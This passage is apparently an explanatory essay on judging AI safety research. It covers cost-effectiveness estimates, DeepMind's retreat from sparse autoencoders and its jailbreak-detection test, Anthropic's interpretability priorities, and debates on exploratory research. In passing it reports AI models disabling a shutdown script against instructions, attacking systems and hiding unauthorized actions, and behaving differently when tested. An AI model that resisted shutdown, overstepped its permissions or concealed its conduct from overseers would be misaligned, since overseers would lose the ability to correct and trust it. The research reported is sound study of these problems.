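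When several routes to impact share a step, the field's overall case is weaker than a long list of routes suggests, but work on the shared step is more valuable. With only one route, making the detector one percentage point more likely to work raises the overall chance of success by half a point. With five, it raises that chance by almost twice as much, because a detector that fails to help in one way may still help in another.

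Even 19% may be too high, because the calculation assumes that once the detector exists, the five routes succeed or fail independently. If three of them also depend on developers caring about the results, those three will tend to fail together. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes a related problem, in which someone makes an outcome look likely by adding up many alternative ways it could happen. Small overestimates for each one add up to a large overestimate for the total.

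### Published estimates

The most detailed public models were built for the Center for AI Safety in 2023. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* measures benefit in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. For each participant, the model multiplies:

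- the chance of becoming a researcher, weighted by the type of job;
- ability;
- hours of research, the relevance of the topic, productivity, a discount for work done later and the chance of still being in AI, all summed over 60 years.

It then subtracts what the same person would have done without the programme. In its simplest example, ten undergraduates each have a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist for 58 years on a relevant topic, and without the programme would have worked on an irrelevant one. The programme therefore produces an expected 11.6 research years, or 58 per million dollars on a budget of $200,000.

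The chance of becoming a researcher is itself a short chain, which runs from pursuing safety seriously, through a good PhD programme or around it, to a research job. But the biggest change in the final figures came from allowing for time:

| Programme | Research years per $1 million, before allowing for time | After |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high-school students | 340 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | 1,000 | 19 |
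| Student group at a top university | 2,800 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | 18,000 | 340 |

"Time" here covers changes in productivity, people leaving AI, and a 20% annual discount on later research. Later research is discounted because new fields often grow exponentially, so early work can influence more of what follows. The student group ranks first if the discount rate is very high and joint last if it is very low. For comparison, paying an unusually able scientist directly for a year scored 170.

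All of these figures measure quantities of research. The model represents the effect of that research on risk, which a theory of impact would need to explain, only through its relevance weights. The Center for AI Safety rated work on trojans (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) as ten times as relevant as work on adversarial robustness, and rating the two equally would give very different results. The post describes its inputs as first-pass guesses and notes that the Atlas figures had not been discussed with that programme's key organisers.

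In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) relates spending directly to existential risk, but for society as a whole. In his model, the ratio of spending on safety to spending on everything else should equal the product of three numbers: the responsiveness of the risk to spending, the size of the risk, and the value of a life measured in years of consumption. With cautious inputs, the ratio is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%. The 0.01 means that spending 1% more would cut the risk by 0.01% of its current level.

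Jones's full baseline gives a much larger answer, 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade, without counting future generations. If the initial risk is 0.5% instead of 1%, this falls to 8.3%. Spending stops being worthwhile mainly when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. Jones had decent evidence for the value of a life, since American government agencies use a standard figure of about $10 million, but he had no comparable evidence for how effective the spending would be. He assumed that spending could remove at most half the risk, and that a full year's GDP would remove half of that, or a quarter of the total. In his simulations, he let both shares vary from roughly zero to one.

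Estimates for individual researchers have the same gap. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* measures impact in microdooms, each a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. If expanding the field from 350 people to 10,000 would cut the risk by ten percentage points, and everyone contributes equally, each career averts about 10 microdooms. Another model in the same post gives 31 for a median professional and 269 for one at the 90th percentile. The invented detector project above would avert 90 if the harm it prevents is existential, which mainly shows how easily invented inputs can produce a respectable figure.

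Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, estimated the value of a safety career for a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania. The calculation combines the chance of catastrophe, the share of that risk that research removes, the student's share of all research, the chance that nobody equally good would have taken the job, and the number of people at stake. Hazem found that a career of 3.6 years before human-level AI arrives is worth as much as donating $5.1 million a year to GiveWell's recommended charities. Hazem was least confident about the second input, a 5% cut in risk for each doubling of total research, because nobody has measured it. According to Hazem, this assumption largely determines whether the estimated reduction in risk from the whole field is 0.03 or 3 percentage points.

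That can't be quite right, because the calculator's default chance of catastrophe is 0.75%, and no research can reduce a 0.75% risk by three percentage points. A reduction that large also requires a much higher initial risk. The default was also a mistake. Hazem had attributed it to the forecasting group Samotsvety, but in May 2026 one of its members pointed out that the group's published estimate was 25%, about 33 times as high. Hazem left the article up to illustrate what sceptical assumptions imply.

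In reply to Hazem, Michael Dickens wrote that the biggest omission was the possibility that safety research does harm, for instance by making AI easier to sell. Yudkowsky agreed and argued that making the effect positive is the whole difficulty. Another commenter pointed to a Rethink Priorities calculator that includes this possibility. By default, it gives a small alignment project a 96.4% chance of having no effect and, if there is an effect, a 70% chance that it is good. The project is then about 2.5% likely to help and 1.1% likely to do harm, so its value depends heavily on a judgment about whether its effect would be good or bad.

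*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* (2026) estimates that each researcher saves 830 years of life under cautious assumptions and 5 million under middling ones. Most of this 6,000-fold gap comes from two guesses about how well the research works. The cautious estimate assumes a 1% chance of cutting the risk by 1%, while the middling one assumes a 50% chance of cutting it by 5%, which multiplies the result by 250. Differences in the number of years at stake and the number of researchers account for the remaining factor of 24.

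### What the numbers are good for

Nobody should quote one of these totals as a finding. A chain is most useful when a reviewer changes one input at a time to see how much the total changes. A step is worth investigating if a plausible change to its estimate would alter the funding decision. Otherwise, the reviewer can leave it as a rough guess.

Reviewers can also use the numbers to find where they disagree, if they compare the steps as well as the totals. A second reviewer might put the probability of a working detector at 0.5, but the probability that a finding changes a developer's decision at only 0.2. With the other steps unchanged, this reviewer's total is also 0.0018. But the first reviewer's total would rise most with better detectors, and the second's with anything that makes developers act on results. The two could then discuss evidence about how findings affect decisions, such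 as how often developers have held back a model after bad test results.

A small total isn't a good reason to reject a project. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, lowering its probability by 0.00009 would save 720,000 lives on average. A project that did this for $500,000 would spend less than a dollar per life, while GiveWell's best charities need $3,000 or more to save one. Even if the gain were a thousand times smaller, the project would still cost less per life.

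That should make a funder suspicious, because almost any safety proposal would pass the same test. The relevant comparison is with other safety projects competing for the same money, and it works only if the same people have rated them all in the same way. Rohin Shah's objection that auditing needs many things to go right also applies to many routes whose supporters have written down fewer steps. A funder who rejected every proposal whose probabilities multiply to a small number would favour applicants who left steps out. An applicant who wrote only "better detectors make AI safer" and rated that at 0.1 would score more than fifty times as high as the careful applicant with five steps.

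One commenter on *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* argued that simple estimates are far too high because most research loses its influence soon after publication. The commenter thought grant evaluators should instead rely on their intuitions about which kinds of research are valuable. But those intuitions contain the same guesses about effectiveness and are harder for others to check. In a 2025 comment on *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Claire Zabel argued that AI changes so quickly that cost-effectiveness estimates need constant updating, which makes each one less useful than it would be in global health. She gave mechanistic interpretability as an example. A funder with limited time may therefore do better to estimate the two or three steps most likely to change the decision, date the estimates, and write down what result would change them.

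## How theories of impact have been revised when results came in

Writing down what would change an estimate helps only if someone later checks whether it has happened. Two interpretability teams, at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, have publicly changed course and explained why in enough detail for others to judge their reasons.

### What DeepMind hoped for from sparse autoencoders

In 2024 Google DeepMind's interpretability team had two main goals: to build sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for larger models, and to do more basic science on them. A model's internal activity is a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning. An SAE rewrites it as a sum of a few features:

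x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here x is the activity at one point in the model and b is a constant. Each d is a fixed direction that stands for one feature, and each f is how active that feature is. For any word, almost all the f's are zero. If each feature matched one concept, a researcher could tell which concepts the model was using.

The team hoped this would give it a readable version of any internal activity, which would make much of the rest of interpretability far easier, from debugging strange behaviour to detecting deception. At its most ambitious, the team hoped the features would be the model's own true concepts. Improving this step looked unusually valuable because so many uses depended on it.

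Researchers judged SAEs mainly by sparsity, which is how few features are active at once, and approximation error, which is how much information the SAE loses. They often measured the error by replacing the model's activity with the SAE's reconstruction and checking how much worse the model became at predicting the next word. Allowing more active features reduces the error but makes the result harder to interpret, so researchers counted a new design as progress if it had less error at the same sparsity, as several did.

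The error figures could make SAEs look much more accurate than they were. Suppose a model's prediction loss (lower is better) is normally 2.0, rises to 12.0 when researchers blank out the activity at one point, and is 2.3 when they insert the SAE's version instead. The SAE has then "recovered" 97% of the loss. But Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs usually made a model predict text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Leo Gao, another interpretability researcher, agreed that the usual percentage was misleadingly high. Neel Nanda replied that "we just don't know how to evaluate SAE quality".

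A more accurate error figure would not have solved this. Looking back in December 2025, Google DeepMind's team wrote that zero error would have been fantastic but was never realistic, and that nobody knew what a smaller error meant. Without knowing how small the error had to be for an SAE to help catch a deceptive model, researchers could not have used any figure to judge whether the approach was working or when to stop. The team thinks it learned little about its original hope in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's influential 2023 paper on the method.

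### The test on harmful requests

The team eventually tried a different kind of test, reasoning that if SAEs were going to help with ambitious tasks later, they should already make possible something that was hard without them. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind published the results in March 2025.

The team chose to detect harmful requests, including those disguised with a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get around a model's refusals. The obvious alternative to an SAE was a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in the model's activity. A probe can learn accidental patterns in its training examples. The team expected a detector built from a few readable features to learn such patterns less often, and so do better on unfamiliar prompts.

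They trained the detectors on the internal activity of Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, as it processed 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful prompts included one of four jailbreaks. Other prompts looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The main test used 3,850 prompts from different datasets, with two new jailbreaks and new kinds of harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as requests for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous question.

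| Detector | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the model's activity | Nearly perfect, including on unfamiliar prompts |
| One SAE feature | Could not fit even the training data |
| About 20 SAE features | Fitted the training data, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar prompts |
| SAE features after extra training on chats | Closed about half the gap to the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the SAE's rebuilt activity | Significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts than a probe on the original activity |

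The extra training was meant to make the comparison fair. DeepMind's original SAEs had not been trained on the model's own conversations, so they might have missed features that matter mostly in chats. The team tried several ways of correcting this, and all worked about equally well.

The last row is the most informative because it compares the same kind of probe with and without the SAE. The probe did worse when it was given only the activity rebuilt by the SAE, which suggests that the SAE had lost information about harmful intent. Smith and colleagues also considered other explanations, including that the model might have no single concept of harmful intent. In that case, the SAE could be working as intended while the probe combined many concepts. The practical conclusion is the same for somebody who wants to detect harmful requests.

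SAEs did help in one way, by revealing that harmful and harmless prompts in the training data were formatted differently, for example in whether they ended with a bracket. The team corrected this, which made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs, because the linear probe might otherwise have learned the same accidental pattern. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simple methods were about as good as SAEs at exposing problems like this.

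### From a bad result to a decision

This test was only one reason the team changed course. Other researchers had reported poor results from using SAEs to steer models or make them forget things. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reported that detectors built from SAEs did not consistently beat simpler ones in difficult conditions, and that the results had become substantially more negative since an earlier post. It also warned that reconstruction error might be a poor guide to practical usefulness. Most of the clear successes Smith and colleagues knew of were in narrow settings, such as recognising a regular expression, a pattern used to search text.

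They reasoned that no single failure proved much, since nobody yet knew which tasks suited SAEs. But if SAEs were a big step forward, tasks where they won should have been easier to find. Suppose a transformative tool would beat simple methods on half of such tasks, and a merely useful one on 15%. A funder who starts out thinking the two equally likely should lower the probability of "transformative" from 50% to about 37% after one failure, and to about 11% after four.

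That calculation treats the four failures as independent, but they were not fully independent. Nanda and Rajamanoharan, for instance, worked on both DeepMind's test and the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues. The four failures should therefore change the estimate less than four independent ones would, but more than a single failure would.

The team gave SAE research lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in it. It did not call the method useless, and said it might resume the work if it found a particularly important and tractable question or if somebody made significant progress on the main flaws. It noted that one recent design, the Matryoshka SAE, seemed to have made substantial progress on two of those flaws.

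SAEs remained good at finding things nobody had thought to look for. In one project, researchers studying why models make up facts came across features that seemed to be active only for people or things the model knew about. Steering the model with these features could make it invent answers or say "I don't know" to easy questions. SAEs have also helped researchers extract a hidden goal and discover that models plan ahead. OpenAI used them in a similar way in its search for the "toxic persona" feature. But DeepMind's team found that when researchers already know what they want to detect, they do better to collect examples of it and train a probe.

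The theory of impact changed along with the amount of work. Originally, SAEs were supposed to make a model's activity readable, and nearly everything else would follow from that. Under the revised theory, researchers use SAEs to find possible explanations, which they have to test by other means. This benefit is much smaller, but there are several examples of it.

### Why the team stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering

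By the end of 2025 DeepMind's team had also given up a larger ambition, to explain everything that a network computes. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* it gave several technical reasons:

- SAEs and similar tools still had significant approximation error, which showed no sign of going away.
- Networks appear to use superposition, meaning that they represent more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. This is especially hard to untangle when a concept is also spread over several layers.
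- When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts can compensate. This self-repair makes it hard to tell what the disabled part was doing.
- Modern models write long chains of thought and use outside tools, so there is far more to explain.
- Researchers have made some progress on building networks that are easier to understand in the first place, but there was no sign that this would become cheap enough for the most advanced models.

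The team also found that it could do useful work without a complete explanation. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems when it learned that it was about to be shut down. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after being told to allow the shutdown. Nanda thought the model might be protecting itself, but a colleague read its chain of thought, which suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When the team told the model that allowing the shutdown took priority over the maths, it always complied. The team was prepared to use more complicated methods but didn't need them.

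Timing also mattered, because the team wants its work to pay off within about ten years and puts enough weight on advanced AI arriving in two to five years to favour work that would help by then. In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Nanda described moving from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". Someone confident that there is more time could accept all the technical reasons and still keep working on complete explanations. The team says that it can't rule out success with more time and investment, and that it doesn't want such work to stop.

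### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had spent years on a similar goal, breaking networks down into understandable components and describing how these produce behaviour. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reported that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team now concentrates on work it expects to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

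Lindsey agrees with DeepMind that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but focuses more on what safety work now needs. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions. Anthropic has to find out why and explain it to the public. These investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

Another reason is that a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

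DeepMind solved the shutdown puzzle in 2025 by reading the model's chain of thought, and results like this made complicated tools look unnecessary. The same comparison could turn out differently on a model that writes down less of its reasoning. When a simple method beats an interpretability tool, the result depends partly on the models available at the time, so a theory of impact that relies on it should state the date and the model.

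Anthropic's researchers have used tools such as the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which translates a model's internal activity into ordinary text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built the NLA from two copies of the model they wanted to study. One copy describes the activity in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. They trained the two copies together, so the descriptions have to contain enough information for the reconstruction.

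Like SAEs, NLAs are trained for accurate reconstruction, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested them on the job they were meant to do. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with NLAs did better than agents with the comparison methods, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, NLAs also revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers checked these findings with independent methods.

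The copy of the model that writes the descriptions can invent things that aren't in the activity it describes. Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools of this kind in production, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, so for now they can only be an extra layer.

The team still does some basic science on how models think and how they generalise from their training. The work on generalisation has a fairly direct use, since developers want to predict how a change in training will affect a model's alignment. The team has also started studying model cognition at different levels of abstraction, which doesn't require breaking everything down into small components first.

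Anthropic's move is only weak evidence that DeepMind's was right. The two teams read each other's work, and DeepMind's main example of useful research was the Sonnet 4.5 audit by Lindsey's own team. Both teams work for companies that must decide whether to release new models, so they can use partial answers immediately. A university group has less reason to hurry and may be better placed to try something that takes ten years.

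### The case for aiming at full understanding

Some researchers think the field is giving up too early. Leo Gao defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025, the same month as DeepMind's essay. Gao's earlier exchange with Bushnaq includes an idea for measuring progress towards it. Besides measuring how accurately an SAE reconstructs activity, researchers could test whether they can give necessary and sufficient conditions for each feature to become active. An explanation that a feature responds to dogs would fail if the feature were also active for cats, or inactive for some dogs. This test measures understanding more directly than reconstruction error or success at detecting jailbreaks.

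A more surprising challenge came from Goodfire, an interpretability company. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence that made SAEs seem necessary. Early studies had found neurons that responded to several apparently unrelated things, such as both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, which implied that researchers had to untangle the network with a second model, such as an SAE, before they could study it.

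Cammarata helped find the original example of superposition, in which an image model seemed to spread its concept of a car over neurons for dogs. He now thinks the example was a mistake, because no later part of the network uses that combination of neurons to recover the car. He also returned to InceptionV1, the image model used in much of this early work. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99–100% of them were easy to interpret after he made ordinary improvements to the design without changing the model's size or training data.

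Language models also looked more interpretable. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" had one main function and about 7% had two related ones. He did not yet understand 2–4%. In 2023, an OpenAI project he had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes many of the apparent mixtures to a single function broadening gradually. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

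If Cammarata is right, researchers were using the wrong tool, and the poor results of 2025 count against SAEs but not against the goal of understanding networks completely. Of the obstacles DeepMind listed, superposition would disappear or at least matter much less, but self-repair and long chains of thought would remain. Even after learning what each neuron responds to, researchers would still have to explain how thousands of neurons together produce a decision.

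The figures are rough. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how strong a neuron's response must be to count, and on what counts as one job. He gave an overall number mainly because early reviewers felt lost without one.

Goodfire also reported that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a language model raised its loss by only 2.9%. The forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises the work but points out that such results depend on the text used to test the model. Safety researchers worry most about unusual situations, so the post asks for the same analysis on jailbreaks, nonsense text and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. It also suggests testing whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does. Bushnaq's warning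 about SAEs applies here too, since a small rise in loss can hide a large drop in ability.

Critics have also attacked the way pragmatic researchers measure success. Interpretability researchers do the extra work of looking inside a model, but then compete on a practical task with people who don't. Because only the task score decides which projects continue, researchers gradually stop asking whether they have learned anything about how the model works. NLAs fit this criticism because they can help with an audit even though nobody can tell which part of the model's activity led to a particular description.

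The DeepMind team's partial answer is that a proxy task can test a prediction that follows from an explanation. For example, if a single direction in a model's activity controls whether it refuses requests, then removing that direction should make the model answer requests it would normally refuse. Researchers can check this without outperforming other methods on a practical task. The team considers comparison with simpler methods less important for a project that contributes understanding than for one that contributes a new tool.

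This deals with explanations that already make predictions, so it doesn't help somebody who expects to work for five years before reaching such an explanation. DeepMind's team would judge ambitious research by its results on tasks, as it judges everything else, and admits that this view is controversial.

### Goodhart's law

The dispute over task scores is partly about Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A measure tracks a goal only under certain conditions. People trying hard to improve the measure will find ways to raise it that don't help with the goal, and these are often easier than the ways that do.

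DeepMind's example is its lie detector that recognises only open admissions. On a benchmark made up mostly of such admissions, a better score may at first mean a better detector. But once researchers start choosing designs by score, they will favour the designs that are best at spotting admissions, even if nobody cheats, and whether or not those designs catch strategic lies.

SAEs had a similar problem before anyone tested them on practical tasks. Researchers kept the designs with less error at a given sparsity, but those designs were not reliably more useful. Practical tasks made failure easier to see, but a method can also do well on them without advancing the real goal. DeepMind's team therefore advises researchers to keep asking how this could happen and to test on different data. The harmful-request test included two jailbreaks kept out of training, and without them the version with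 20 SAE features would have appeared to work well.

### A checklist for revision

Before starting, a researcher can write down three things that will make the theory of impact easier to revise:

1. a result expected by a particular date;
2. a measure tied to a step in the route;
3. a finding that would end the project.

In January 2024, the team might have written this about SAEs: "By July, a detector built from at most 20 SAE features will recognise harmful requests that use new jailbreaks at least as well as a linear probe. If it still does worse after we have trained the SAE on chats, and SAEs also lose to simple methods on a second, unrelated task, we will stop trying to improve SAEs and use them only for discovery." The team could have run this test without knowing how much approximation error was too much.

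The deadline keeps researchers from continuing a project just because it is still interesting. DeepMind's team aims for two weeks, which may be too short if experiments are slow or expensive. Researchers who reach the deadline without a useful task may extend it once, with a new deadline. The team also suggests talking to someone outside the project at that point, since people who have spent months on a method are poor judges of whether it has failed.

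It helps to choose the measure by asking what the eventual user of the research needs to be true. In a well-known experiment that Nanda described to Wiblin, researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome and gave train directions there. The edit may have added a very strong new association that drowned out the old one, rather than replacing the fact as it appeared to. After a mention of the Eiffel Tower, such a model can also say that Barack Obama was born in Rome.

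A developer who wants to release an open model that knows nothing about bioweapons should measure how much effort it takes to bring that knowledge back. Asking the model questions only tests whether it will produce the knowledge. Anyone who downloads the model can change it, and undoing suppression is much easier than teaching the knowledge again.

The finding that would end the project should be realistically possible. "We will stop if SAEs turn out to be useless" is too weak a condition, because almost any method is useful for something. One unlucky experiment should also not be enough to end the project, so the example above requires failure on two different tasks.

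Researchers should record why they stopped a project, because it can restart if those reasons no longer hold. Goodfire's results give DeepMind's team, or anyone else, a reason to repeat the harmful-request test. Gemma is an open model, so an outsider could build a detector from 20 of its neurons instead of 20 SAE features, and see whether it recognises the new jailbreaks as well as the linear probe did.

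## Whether the requirement works against exploratory research

A researcher who writes down an expected result, a deadline and a reason to quit has to know roughly what the research is for. Richard Ngo, the safety researcher who objected to Segerie's way of judging interpretability, thinks the most important discoveries often come from people who don't know what their research is for. He worries that asking them for a theory of impact steers them away from that kind of research.

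In a 2023 comment, Ngo told Segerie that theories of impact were the wrong type of reasoning to apply to new science. He argued that nobody could have described the useful applications of electricity before anyone knew what it was, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical use. He raised the same objection in a December 2025 comment on Google DeepMind's essay on pragmatic interpretability, asking readers to imagine Newton and Darwin considering only plans that would work within ten years.

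The argument has three premises:

1. Major discoveries open up uses that nobody could have described beforehand.
2. A requirement to describe the use beforehand therefore rejects the work that leads to them.
3. AI safety needs discoveries of this kind.

Ngo also expects that thinking in terms of theories of change, comparative advantage and ten-year payoffs makes people less likely to do important science, even if no funder ever turns them down.

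### What a curious researcher can say in advance

David Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) replies to DeepMind by telling Galileo's story in more detail. In 1609 Galileo heard about a Dutch spyglass, built his own within days, and soon improved its magnification from three times to twenty. He showed it to the Venetian Senate from the bell tower in St Mark's Square by pointing it at ships fifty miles away. The senators saw its military potential and doubled his salary. Galileo then turned it to the sky, for no practical reason, and saw the moons of Jupiter.

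A commenter objected that this made Galileo sound idly curious, when he had been trying to answer the great questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help. Bau agreed and added a passage about Copernicus, who had proposed sixty years earlier that the Earth goes round the Sun. Most philosophers still dismissed this idea as a calculating trick.

Galileo could not have described what his discovery would be used for, but he could have named the question, explained why people disagreed about it, and said what he might see that would help settle it. A reviewer can ask exploratory researchers for the same things without asking how their findings will be used.

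The senators' decision doesn't fully support either side. They rewarded a use they could understand, looking at ships, and still got the telescope. But that use had little to do with why people still talk about Galileo's telescope, so their judgment of its impact was a poor guide to its value. Galileo would have missed Jupiter's moons if they had insisted that he look only at ships.

Whether the requirement works against exploratory research also depends on how much detail it calls for. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks, one of the most open-ended in safety research, and still explains how pursuing it could make AI safer. Gao argues that advanced AI will probably look very different from current models. The better researchers understand why an alignment method works, the more likely it is to keep working on later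 systems, or at least to give some warning before it fails. He compares using a method without that understanding to fixing software by changing random settings until the problem goes away, with no idea when it will come back.

This route has no named user, decision or date, so it would do badly on a form that required them, but it would probably pass a test that required only a plausible story. Ngo's second premise is therefore true of strict requirements and much less true of loose ones.

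Ngo's examples are also all successes. Many people have followed their curiosity and found nothing useful, and a funder at the time would have had to tell them apart from Newton.

### Whether the argument justifies any research

Segerie made this point in his reply to Ngo. He thought the argument proved too much, because researchers on any subject could claim their work might have uses nobody can imagine. He asked Ngo what kind of reasoning would be better. He thought the only way to tell whether a research direction is promising is to weigh that direction's merits against its difficulties.

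Ngo favoured interpretability because he thought it was the best bet for a more principled understanding of how deep learning works, which he considered reason enough to recommend it. He still agreed that too many junior researchers were probably working on it. He also wanted more forward-chaining towards work that gives useful feedback and some understanding of how the world works. He thought most alignment researchers do too little of this and most machine learning researchers do too little backchaining.

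A project can fail either test, by not aiming at anything fundamental or by giving no useful feedback, so Ngo's argument doesn't justify every research project. But neither test is about catastrophe. Someone who only wanted to build more powerful AI could use them to choose the same project, so they don't answer Segerie's question about harm.

Researchers can also compare projects by how well they serve a scientific goal. Another commenter told Ngo that someone who wants a principled understanding of deep learning should work on it directly, through mathematical theories of how networks learn. Interpretability would then help by showing where a theory breaks down. If a theory explained 80% of a model's behaviour, researchers could look for the causes of the other 20%. Ngo replied that a grand theory would have to connect neural networks to the real world, and that mathematical theories of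 learning did little to help with this. He added that interpretability had already found fundamental phenomena, such as superposition.

Superposition illustrates how hard exploratory research is to judge. If Cammarata is right about it, one of the field's best-known discoveries was partly a mistake, which is a reason not to trust an insight just because it seems deep. But he reached his view after many months of studying neurons and circuits, and a funder who wanted a practical result every few weeks might well have stopped him.

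### Whether safety needs breakthroughs

In 2025 Ngo extended his complaint beyond interpretability. He wrote that many safety researchers of his generation had a "marginalist" mindset, and that whole areas of the field, such as evaluations, safety cases and much policy work, did not aspire to solve misalignment.

Rohin Shah replied that the vast majority of progress comes from marginalist approaches, so anyone who thinks such approaches can succeed should generally favour them. He gave several examples of work that could prevent a catastrophe, including monitoring a model's chain of thought and AI control, which aims to get safe work out of models that may be misaligned. He accepted that researchers might not know in advance that this work had solved the problem.

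Ngo then said that "marginalist" had been the wrong word because it combined two complaints. One was about researchers who no longer try to make models more aligned, and whose work matters mainly through its effect on politics. The other was about researchers who do try, but with engineering-type approaches, and he would like more science-type ones. He said a science-type approach could reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and that if it works, people will know in advance that it will.

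Both complaints can apply to DeepMind's main example, stopping models from acting differently when tested. This work could be part of an engineering process for fixing misaligned models, but Ngo worries that it could also drift into producing evidence to convince politicians and company leaders. Shah points out that "engineering" in Ngo's sense covers much of what most people would call science, including a lot of academic work.

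Ngo thinks a researcher's contribution is reliably good only if the researcher is attempting something principled. He thinks roughly the only areas that meet this standard are mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations (theoretical work on how intelligent agents reason and choose). He is confused about whether evaluations and almost all governance work are good, bad or neutral. He rejected the view that everyone will die unless somebody understands intelligence from first principles, and put the chance of doom below 50%.

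This changes the third premise. AI safety might succeed without a breakthrough, but Ngo thinks that would take luck, and he would prefer not to rely on it. Shah thinks that any part of the field, including scientific work, has at least a 10% chance of making things worse, though he agrees that the chance is lower for scientific work. He still expects incremental work as a whole to reduce risk substantially.

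Shah found Ngo's combination of views strange. In a complicated situation, the chance of success usually follows an S-shaped curve, which is steep in the middle and flat where success is either hopeless or nearly certain. Someone who thinks humanity has a reasonable but uncertain chance should place humanity on the steep part, where many ordinary improvements would help. Ngo's views could still be consistent if he thinks people can't tell which changes are improvements, and his doubts about evaluations and governance suggest he thinks something close to that.

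How much harm a wrong rejection does depends on who is right. If Shah is, a funder who turns away the next Newton still has a set of projects that lowers risk. If Ngo is, the funder's remaining projects may have clear routes to impact but no reliable benefit. Neither has a measurement that settles the question, and one would be hard to get.

### Curiosity and the danger from AI

Wei Dai, who also writes about AI safety, accepted that curiosity drives important discoveries but argued that it had also helped create the danger from AI. He said curiosity was arguably the main driver of AI progress until a few years ago, when money and power became more important. He would hesitate to encourage even safety researchers to follow their curiosity, because some dangers are hard to see, and a researcher who isn't thinking strategically enough can do more harm than good. He thought his own early interest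 in cryptocurrency might have been harmful on balance.

Ngo answered that AI researchers in the first few decades did try to understand cognition, but that with deep learning, especially the kind that relies on ever larger models, researchers put that aim on hold in favour of scores that were easier to measure. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* gives a similar history and adds that the early scientists failed. On this account, the danger came from people who stopped asking how minds work.

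Ngo admitted that it is easy to fit a theory to the past, but he offered a way to test his. If he is right, many researchers should at first have avoided deep learning because it explained so little about cognition. He suspected that they had, but he hadn't checked. Even if they did, this would not resolve Dai's worry that a real theory of intelligence would probably be very useful for building more powerful AI, whatever its discoverer's motives.

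Dai and Ngo also disagreed about how much to rely on reasoning about consequences. Dai thinks a consistently good strategy needs a lot of it, because the world is too complicated and changes too fast for curiosity or good character to be a reliable guide. When Ngo asked for cases where such reasoning had gone well, Dai found it hard to think of really good ones, but offered the game theory of nuclear deterrence and the influence of economics on government policy. Dai said good examples are scarce because humans are so bad at this reasoning. Ngo replied that if people are very bad at something, they should prefer strategies that need less of it.

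Dai's worry is a serious objection to relying heavily on theories of impact, since every step in one is a prediction about consequences. But somebody still has to decide which curious people to pay, and that also requires a prediction. The worry also suggests an easy question for funders to ask before paying for the work. A researcher who can't say what a discovery would be good for can often say who else would want it.

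### Google DeepMind's rules for exploratory projects

Google DeepMind's team concedes much to Ngo. It responds to the objection that its method gives up breakthroughs for quick wins by saying, "We think this might be true!" Team members disagree about how much to prioritize curiosity-driven work, but they agree that ideally some of the field should do it. They expect the field to do too much of it anyway, because many researchers find it the most appealing kind of work.

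Ngo sees too little exploratory research, and DeepMind's team sees too much. Both may be right, because DeepMind's team is mostly describing interpretability researchers, while Ngo is describing AI safety as a whole, including people who work on policy.

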